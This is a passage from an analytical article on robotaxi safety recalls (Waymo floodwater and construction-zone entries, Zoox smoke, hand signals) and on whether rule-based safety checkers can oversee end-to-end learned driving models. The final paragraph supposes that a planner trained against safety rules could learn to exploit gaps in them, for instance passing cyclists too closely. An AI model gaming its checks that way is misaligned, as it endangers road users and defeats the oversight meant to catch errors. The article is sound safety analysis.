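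A path checker could have used that detection to reject the path. A rule against ever entering water of unknown depth would be simple, but it would make robotaxis stop for large puddles, sometimes on roads where stopping risks a rear-end collision. A geometric collision-avoidance system might not help, because still water is as flat as a road. Calm water can also reflect a lidar beam away from the car, which leaves a gap in the data. The method in Zoox's patent intervenes when the road surface seems to end, so it might stop the car for such a gap, but it might also stop for a harmless wet patch that reflects the beam the same way.

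On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted driving by weather and location and changed its maps. This interim remedy made cars less likely to encounter flooding but did not change how they respond to it. The remedy works only if Waymo can tell in time where flooding is likely. SFist (2026) reported that about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas. In its reply to the recall filing, NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the permanent remedy.

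Zoox's July 2026 recall involved a robotaxi that failed to detect heavy smoke and drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas, The Next Web reports. Zoox's collision-avoidance system has its own perception, but smoke can weaken its sensors too. The vehicle also can't brake for everything hazy, because city cars drive through exhaust and steam every day. Part of the danger in Las Vegas was that firefighters were working nearby, and a system that looks for obstacles in the next few seconds of travel isn't designed to infer that from smoke.

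### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's recall 26E035 covers 13 entries into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

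In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* adds that cars passed flashing lights as well as signs and cones. The filing mentions no hardware fault, and NHTSA classified the recall under self-driving software.

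The second cause would be especially hard for a collision checker to catch. Waymo doesn't identify the other hazards, but one could be a truck drifting toward the robotaxi's lane while the lane on the other side is closed. The closed lane may contain no vehicles for several hundred meters, so a planner that mainly prioritizes avoiding the truck will tend to choose it. RSS and the Safety Force Field would both accept the move because there is nobody in the lane to collide with. To reject it, a checker would have to account for the cones closing the lane and the workers who may be farther along it. It would also need to allow the move if the only alternative were a certain collision with the truck.

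Speed then determines how much a collision-avoidance system can do inside the zone. With the braking figures used earlier, a car needs about 58 meters to stop from 29 meters per second, but about 13 meters from 13 meters per second. If a worker steps out from behind a machine 30 meters ahead, the system can prevent the collision only at the lower speed. Part of Waymo's remedy protects workers by making a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so it no longer has to confirm the zone first.

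The remedy also made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and responding to emergency vehicles, and it gave construction zones higher priority over other hazards. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to let remote assistants do more when a car enters one. It began updating the cars on June 16 and resumed freeway trips on June 25.

The 13 entries took place on three days. Several cars probably encountered the same closure on April 19 and again on May 18, and they made the same mistake because they ran the same software. This is another common-cause failure across a fleet, and it means the 13 entries amount to fewer than 13 separate tests of the software. Warning every other car as soon as the first detected that it was among cones might have prevented later entries, but the filing gives no times of day, so outsiders can't tell how many.

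### Eleven more entries and the California ban

The June remedy did not solve the problem. Waymo reported eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, 2026, according to the filing for recall 26E086 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to the filing (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 cases.

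The dates matter for judging the November update. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 to November 5, which would put it before the update, but the date in the filing is November 9. Both probably refer to the same incident. If so, the update had already been released when it happened, though it may not have reached all three cars.

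A different problem arose that week on Interstate 280, where the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers do this by turning on their lights and weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold back the cars behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass, briefly using the shoulder, until the police blocked it. Its path may have been free of obstacles the whole way. A checker could have stopped the car only by recognizing that the officers' movements were an instruction.

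California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to the company's permits for passenger service and driverless testing. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson said the repeated entries were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers, vehicles and equipment were present. The department added that the entries had continued after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

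Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Trips on other streets continue, and Potter adds that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. At the end of November, the company was still working on a permanent remedy. The department wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no date for a decision.

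Taking the cars off freeways is the most dependable of Waymo's remedies so far, because a map is enough to enforce it. Each earlier remedy addressed a way cars had already entered closed lanes. The Phoenix changes covered planned closures, but in May the cars drove between cones. The June software was meant to recognize construction zones more generally, but it still missed some in the fall. The reported entries begin on October 1, more than three months after freeway trips resumed. If there were none in between, those months without an incident were poor evidence that the remedy had worked.

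Eleven entries in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9 is about one every 3.6 days. By a rough calculation, Waymo would need about 109 days of similar freeway driving without an entry to show with 95 percent confidence that a new remedy had cut that rate to a tenth. Because entries come in clusters, it would actually need more days than that. Tests at staged closures, with test drivers on board, could provide the evidence sooner if the closures were varied enough.

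### Hand signals

On November 19, the day Waymo filed the freeway recall, it also filed one about intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo had completed the software update on November 6.

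The car apparently stopped following the instruction once it could no longer detect the person who gave it. Cruise's software had made the opposite mistake with the articulated bus, when it kept relying on a hidden section that it could no longer measure. No simple rule covers both cases. A car should keep obeying an officer's signal to stop even if a truck passes between them, but it should not rely on an old estimate of a bus's speed when the visible part of the bus is slowing.

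A path checker that uses only the current scene would not have caught the hand-signal error, because the officer was no longer in the scene. A collision-avoidance system could have reduced the harm by braking for the other vehicle or person once a collision was close. The published accounts don't show whether one activated.

### The limits of recalls as evidence

In all of these recalls except Pony.ai's, the system made a wrong judgment while its hardware was working. The cars misjudged how something would move, how hard it was, which rule took priority or whether a lane was open. Backup hardware doesn't protect against such errors. Recalls record only the errors that the fallback layers didn't stop, so they can't show that these layers do little about wrong judgments in general.

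Suppose a fleet has 10,000 dangerous hardware faults and 1,000 dangerous misjudgments. Backup hardware handles 99.9 percent of the faults, which leaves 10. The checkers and collision-avoidance systems stop 90 percent of the misjudgments, which leaves 100. Misjudgments then account for 91 percent of the failures visible outside the company, even though the layers stopped 900 of the 1,000 misjudgments.

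Companies seldom publicly report successful interventions, and the recall form has no field for them. The field for the cause of the defect is blank or marked as not reported in the filings on the articulated bus, the gates and chains, the school buses, the floodwater and the construction zones. The companies instead explain the cause in the defect description, in varying detail. As in the hard-braking recalls, they name only the ADS or its software as the faulty component, so an outsider can't tell whether a layer was absent, stayed inactive or acted too late.

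Waymo comes closest to crediting a lower layer in its school bus filing, where it notes that the sensors and collision-avoidance functions were still working while its cars drove past the buses. The two freeway recalls offer some support for this argument, because neither describes a collision among their combined 24 entries into closed lanes. If the entries were independent, that record would still be compatible with a collision rate of up to 12 percent. They weren't independent, since cars entered the same closures, so the true limit is higher. Some of the closed lanes may also have been empty, in which case no layer was needed to prevent a collision.

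The number of recalls also depends on when a company decides to file and how much it drives, so ranking companies by recalls would favor those that file reluctantly or drive little. Cruise filed voluntarily after a single collision with a bus, and gave transparency as a reason. Waymo filed about gates and chains after 16 collisions and a federal investigation. More driving produces more rare events, and Waymo, which accounts for eight of the 14 recalls in the table, has driven far more than the others. The California State Assembly counts 61.5 million miles for Waymo since 2023 in that state alone, about 20 times Zoox's total of roughly 3 million.

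The remedies are some evidence of where the companies thought the problem lay. In the five filings listed above, the companies changed the driving software, the maps, the operating rules or the ODD. None of the filings describes a new fallback layer or a stricter setting for an existing one. Correcting the main software may have been easier, or a layer able to catch the error may have needed the same ability to interpret school buses and traffic cones that the planner lacked. A company may also have changed a layer and called it a software update.

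Pony.ai's recall is the exception because the error arose in a safety check. In October 2021, one of its driverless test cars in Fremont, California, hit a center divider and a street sign. The software had been driving normally until a diagnostic check wrongly detected a mismatch in the car's location and shut down the driving system during a turn. The car had no safety driver and no other system to complete the turn, so the false alarm caused the crash.

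## Whether the argument survives when planning is learned end to end

A path checker fits easily into a modular stack because the modules already pass readable object lists and trajectories to each other. An end-to-end system is trained as a whole to turn sensor input into driving decisions, and its only readable output may be the final path or steering command. The developer then has to decide what the checker will compare the path against.

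### What changes when the parts train together

In a modular stack, engineers train the perception network to match human-made labels, such as a box around each cyclist. If the car drives badly, they can check the object list to see whether perception or planning failed.

In joint training, errors in the final trajectory also change the perception part of the network. Training favors whatever internal numbers help the car drive, and these may mean nothing to an engineer. Developers can keep a readable object list by training the network on both tasks at once:

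total training error = driving error + w × labeling error

The weight w sets how much the list's accuracy counts in training. If w is too small, the network can drive well in training while its list becomes inaccurate. Even if the list is accurate, the planning part may work mainly from the internal numbers and so could steer toward a cyclist whom the list shows in the right place. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that correct intermediate features do not guarantee a safe final action.

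If the model produces only a steering command, a checker can still test it against physical limits. At 13 meters per second, a turn with a radius of 20 meters requires a sideways acceleration of 13²/20, or about 8.5 meters per second squared, which is close to the limit of most tires on a dry road. To tell whether the turn leads into a cyclist, the checker also needs the cyclist's position, which the steering command doesn't contain.

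Backup computers, brakes and power supplies respond to faults, so they work the same way whatever software drives the car. Minimal-risk maneuvers are more vulnerable, because if one network plans both ordinary driving and the pull-over, an error in how it interprets the road can affect both.

### The case against hand-built interfaces

Modules lose information when they pass their outputs to one another. Suppose a perception module is 40 percent sure that a shape behind a parked van is a cyclist, but lists only objects above 50 percent. The planner then receives a list with no cyclist in it. A jointly trained network could pass the uncertainty along and learn to slow the car slightly. An object list might also give a cyclist's position, speed and heading but omit the glance over the shoulder that comes before a swerve.

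The Cruise crash of October 2023 involved this kind of loss. A camera showed the trapped woman's legs, but that information never reached the modules that triggered the pullover. An end-to-end model would have had the images, but it would also have needed training to interpret them.

Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, add that end-to-end designs are less prone to inconsistencies between modules and to errors spreading from one module to the next. Waymo argues against pure end-to-end systems but accepts much of this. It describes the industry's early collections of small modules as "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale, and prefers to let data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what is relevant.

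### Waymo keeps some outputs readable

Waymo's Foundation Model combines the two approaches. Waymo trains its parts together, but the model also produces what Waymo calls "compact, materialized structured representations", which include objects, their semantic attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses these to check trajectories while the car is driving, to run simulations efficiently and to give the model feedback during training. A separate validation layer accepts or rejects each trajectory.

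Waymo's best argument for calling the validation layer non-negotiable is that nobody can undo a driving error. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that a car has no refresh button. Even if the validation layer doesn't drive better than the model, it is worth having if it catches some of the model's mistakes without causing too many of its own.

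Thirumalai also said that pure end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale where it operates. Waymo's experience makes this claim somewhat more credible, but Axios reports no figures from the comparison, so outsiders can't tell how far short those systems fell. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favor a company with its head start.

The shared model also creates a risk before the car reaches the road. Waymo builds its simulator and its "Critic", an AI system that looks for bad driving, from the same Foundation Model as the driver. Waymo says that a driver without a good Critic risks "grading its own homework", but a Critic built from the same model may have some of the same gaps. If the Foundation Model never learned what a particular hand signal means, the simulator might not generate the signal and the Critic might not notice when the car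 ignores it. Waymo adapts the model separately for each task, which should reduce the overlap in gaps. Crash reports and police citations avoid the problem because they come from outside the model.

### Nvidia runs two stacks side by side

Nvidia separates the driving model further from its backup. It describes software in which an end-to-end model does the core driving beside a "parallel classical safety stack". It planned to introduce this in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a Level 2 system, which a human driver supervises. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes the same pairing in a car intended for robotaxi service through Uber.

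The vehicle needs some way to choose between the stacks. TechInformed's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to a simpler system when confidence is low. That would help when an unfamiliar scene lowers the model's confidence, but it would not have helped with the cyclist and the parked van, where the network gave 95 percent probability to the wrong forecast. Janssen and colleagues prefer to score the risk of each planned path directly, because a model can be confident and wrong.

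The backup also has to drive well in the scenes it receives. Suppose the end-to-end model plans something dangerous in 100 of a million scenes, and the evaluator hands 10,000 scenes to a conventional stack, including 80 of those 100. If the conventional stack makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 scenes, about 30 dangerous errors remain. But if the 80 scenes are hard for any software, and the conventional stack fails in half of them while keeping its usual error rate in the rest, about 70 remain.

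Nvidia's more recent descriptions leave the size of the backup unclear. *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes "independent safety checks" alongside the Alpamayo driving model, and *NVIDIA Unveils Halos OS as a Security Platform for Robotaxis* mentions rule-based functions that keep AI models within limits. Either phrase could mean a complete second driver or a small set of rules. The Level 4 version has little road evidence behind it so far. Potter reported in October 2026, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, that none of the European projects built on Nvidia's platform was yet a full commercial service on public roads.

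### Tesla and Wayve rely more on the driver itself

Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi develop end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The companies say these systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. Tesla relies on cameras alone, so a lidar- or radar-based check like the one in Zoox's 2020 patent application would require sensors that Tesla doesn't use. Axios doesn't say whether any of them also runs a separate check on the planned path.

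A developer that relies mainly on the model has to show that the model drives safely enough by itself. In a technical brief on safety evaluation, Nvidia puts the human rate at one death per 1 million to 10 million hours of driving and notes that developers often aim for a rate about ten times lower. Demonstrating that lower rate with 95 percent confidence would take 30 million to 300 million hours without a death, or 0.9 billion to 9 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Waymo's total driverless mileage as of mid-2026 was less than a third of the lower figure.

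A separate fallback layer could reduce this burden. If a developer could show that the layer stopped nine out of ten fatal errors, the model itself would only have to match the human rate, which would take a tenth of the distance to demonstrate. But the layer's success rate is also hard to demonstrate, because fatal errors are rare and the layer may miss the same hazards as the model.

Miles with a supervising driver are easier to collect than driverless miles, but Waymo argues that they are a poor substitute because people may handle unfamiliar situations without noticing, which hides those situations from the developer. A company with very many supervised miles could reply that it will encounter more rare events, even if it learns less from each.

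### Baidu's Apollo World

In November 2026, Baidu announced Apollo World, a simulator built on a learned model of traffic. Simulated cars and pedestrians react to the robotaxi, and the simulator feeds the resulting camera and lidar data back into the robotaxi's driving software. Lucia reports that Liang Wang, Baidu's chief driving architect, called it an "examiner" of safety and said that virtual testing helps catch problems before the company widely deploys less predictable end-to-end models.

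Apollo World tests the model before release and can't stop a car from following a bad path on the road, so it is part of the evidence about the driving software rather than a fallback layer.

Gasgoo's *Let AI Train AI, Baidu First Reveals Apollo World Model* (2026) reports that the simulator can drive 100,000 kilometers a day, about as much as one supervised test car drives in three years. Baidu's Apollo Go fleet drove 34 million kilometers on the road in the third quarter, or about 370,000 a day. The simulator's value must therefore come from which scenes it runs, since it can repeat a near-collision hundreds of times with small changes. Its results depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave. If they give way more readily than real cyclists in Wuhan, a driving model that pushes ahead will pass in simulation.

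Less is public about the software in the cars. ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* describes an Apollo Go stack rebuilt around a driving foundation model. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Baidu stellt Weltmodell Apollo World vor* that 100 robotaxis already use a new architecture. If that architecture is end to end, the main question is whether anything separate checks the path it plans. Neither Gasgoo's nor Lucia's coverage of the launch mentions an onboard check.

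### What a backstop can still catch

A Simplex-style checker doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it can also test paths from an end-to-end model. What it can catch depends on where its inputs come from:

| Dangerous plan | Fixed rules that use the driving model's outputs | Fixed rules with separate perception |
|---|---|---|
| A turn too sharp for the tires | Reject it | Reject it |
| A path into a cyclist missing from the model's object list | Accept it | Reject it if the separate sensors or software detect the cyclist |
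| A path too close to a car whose speed the model overestimates | May accept it | Reject it if the separate speed estimate is accurate |
| A path into a closed but empty lane | Reject it only if the model's outputs mark the lane as closed | Reject it only if the separate perception recognizes the closure |

The first row depends on the car's speed, which it can measure at the wheels, and on an assumption about grip. The argument for a backstop is as strong for this row as it was with older software. It is nearly as strong for solid obstacles if the checker detects them itself.

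The argument is weaker when the checker takes its object list from the model that planned the path, as Waymo's validation layer may do. The list still helps when the model perceives the scene correctly but plans badly, as when a Waymo car detected floodwater and drove into it.

Misinterpretations of a scene are the hardest errors to catch. In 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes that may have had no obstacle for hundreds of meters. In Waymo's example of the burning vehicle, a rule about distance would let the car take the clear lane. To reject that path, a checker has to identify the fire as a danger, which today requires learned software.

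A learned checker can make the same mistakes as a learned driver, particularly if both learned from the same data. It may also be slow. Waymo says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have weak spatial understanding on their own. Baidu's Wang says each safety decision must take no more than a thirtieth of a second (DoNews, *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界*, 2026). Speed matters less for some errors in interpreting a scene. A car moving at 29 meters per second takes almost seven seconds to reach a lane closure 200 meters ahead, so a slow learned checker could look for closures and fires while a fast fixed one looks for obstacles. The slow checker would still lack the simplicity that Simplex relies on.

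### Experiments with checks around end-to-end drivers

Researchers have tested such checks mainly in simulation. SafetyNet, an early design from the ride-hailing company Lyft, ran a rule-based fallback layer beside a neural planner, according to *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026). Three experiments from 2026 applied a check to newer end-to-end driving systems.

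*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds five fixed rules to TransFuser v6, a driving model that uses cameras, lidar and radar, without retraining it. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule limits braking, throttle or steering, and the guard replaces an unsafe command with the nearest one that satisfies every limit. For a hazard d meters ahead, the highest safe speed is √(2bd), where b is the braking rate. If b is 4 meters per second squared and a red light is 18 meters away, the highest safe speed is 12 meters per second, so a car doing 13 would have to brake.

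In tests of rare situations, the guard raised the success rate by 15 percent and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53 percent. The average driving score did not change, so it did not reflect these improvements.

The guard gets most of its information about the scene from the network it is guarding. The exception is a radar channel that treats any solid object on the planned path as an obstacle without classifying it, much like Zoox's geometric method. This could detect an animal or debris that the network had never learned to recognize. However, the guard narrows the corridor it checks when the network plans a sustained sideways movement, so that it doesn't block a sensible maneuver around an obstacle. The corridor would also narrow if the network swerved without good reason.

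Janssen and colleagues used a complete conventional planner as the fallback for an end-to-end driving network, TransFuser++. A separate component scored TransFuser++'s planned path for risk, using rules about lanes, right of way and emergency vehicles. Under one rule, the car must give way at an intersection if an emergency vehicle will probably enter within 10 seconds. When the risk was too high, the conventional planner took over. In simulated scenes where another vehicle ran a red light, the combination had 89 percent fewer collisions than the network alone.

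That result is encouraging evidence for the rules but weaker evidence about perception. The risk component took other vehicles' positions from the network, but their speeds, their lanes and whether they were emergency vehicles came directly from the simulator, without error. A real car would have to detect the ambulance first. The fallback planner also used the same risk map as the component that activated it, so both would miss any hazard absent from the map.

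*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) modifies DiffusionDrive, which was among the best driving models on the NAVSIM benchmark. DiffusionDrive averaged 88.1 out of 100 but scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes because it hit something, left the drivable area or went the wrong way. *DriveSafer* adds penalties for unsafe paths during training. On the road, it would also generate slight variations on the model's top-ranked path, compare them with the second- and third-ranked paths, and take the safest. The number of scenes scoring zero fell to 340.

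The component scores show where the improvement came from:

| NAVSIM score | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the drivable area | 96.2 | 98.7 |
| Avoiding collisions | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Keeping enough time to collision | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Overall | 88.1 | 90.3 |

Failures to stay in the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the collision score barely changed. The system checked the drivable area against a map, which doesn't depend on the network, but checked for collisions using the network's own predictions of where other road users would go. These results are consistent with the idea that a check helps most when it uses information independent of the network. They don't prove it, because the training also changed, collisions may be harder to prevent, and the method assumes that the car knows its position on the map to within a fraction of a lane.

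The benchmarks also differ in how much they can show. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that in the version of NAVSIM that produces these scores, the model plans once from recorded data and other road users don't react. A correction that avoids one collision but causes another ten seconds later would count as a success. Bench2Drive, one of the two benchmarks Patiño Idarraga and colleagues used, lets the car's actions change what happens next. Older tests that compared a planned path with a human driver's were weaker than either. Sural and Rajkumar note that models with no sensor input beat the leading systems on one of them.

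*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists two drawbacks of running checks while the car is driving: they can hide weaknesses in the planner, and they can leave the car stuck when the planner keeps proposing a path that the check rejects. Developers can instead build the check into training, so that the planner learns to avoid rejected paths, but such a check may be harder to certify, according to the survey. It could also teach the planner to exploit gaps in the rules. For instance, if a rule checked only the position of the car's center, the planner could learn to pass cyclists with the car's mirrors too close to them.
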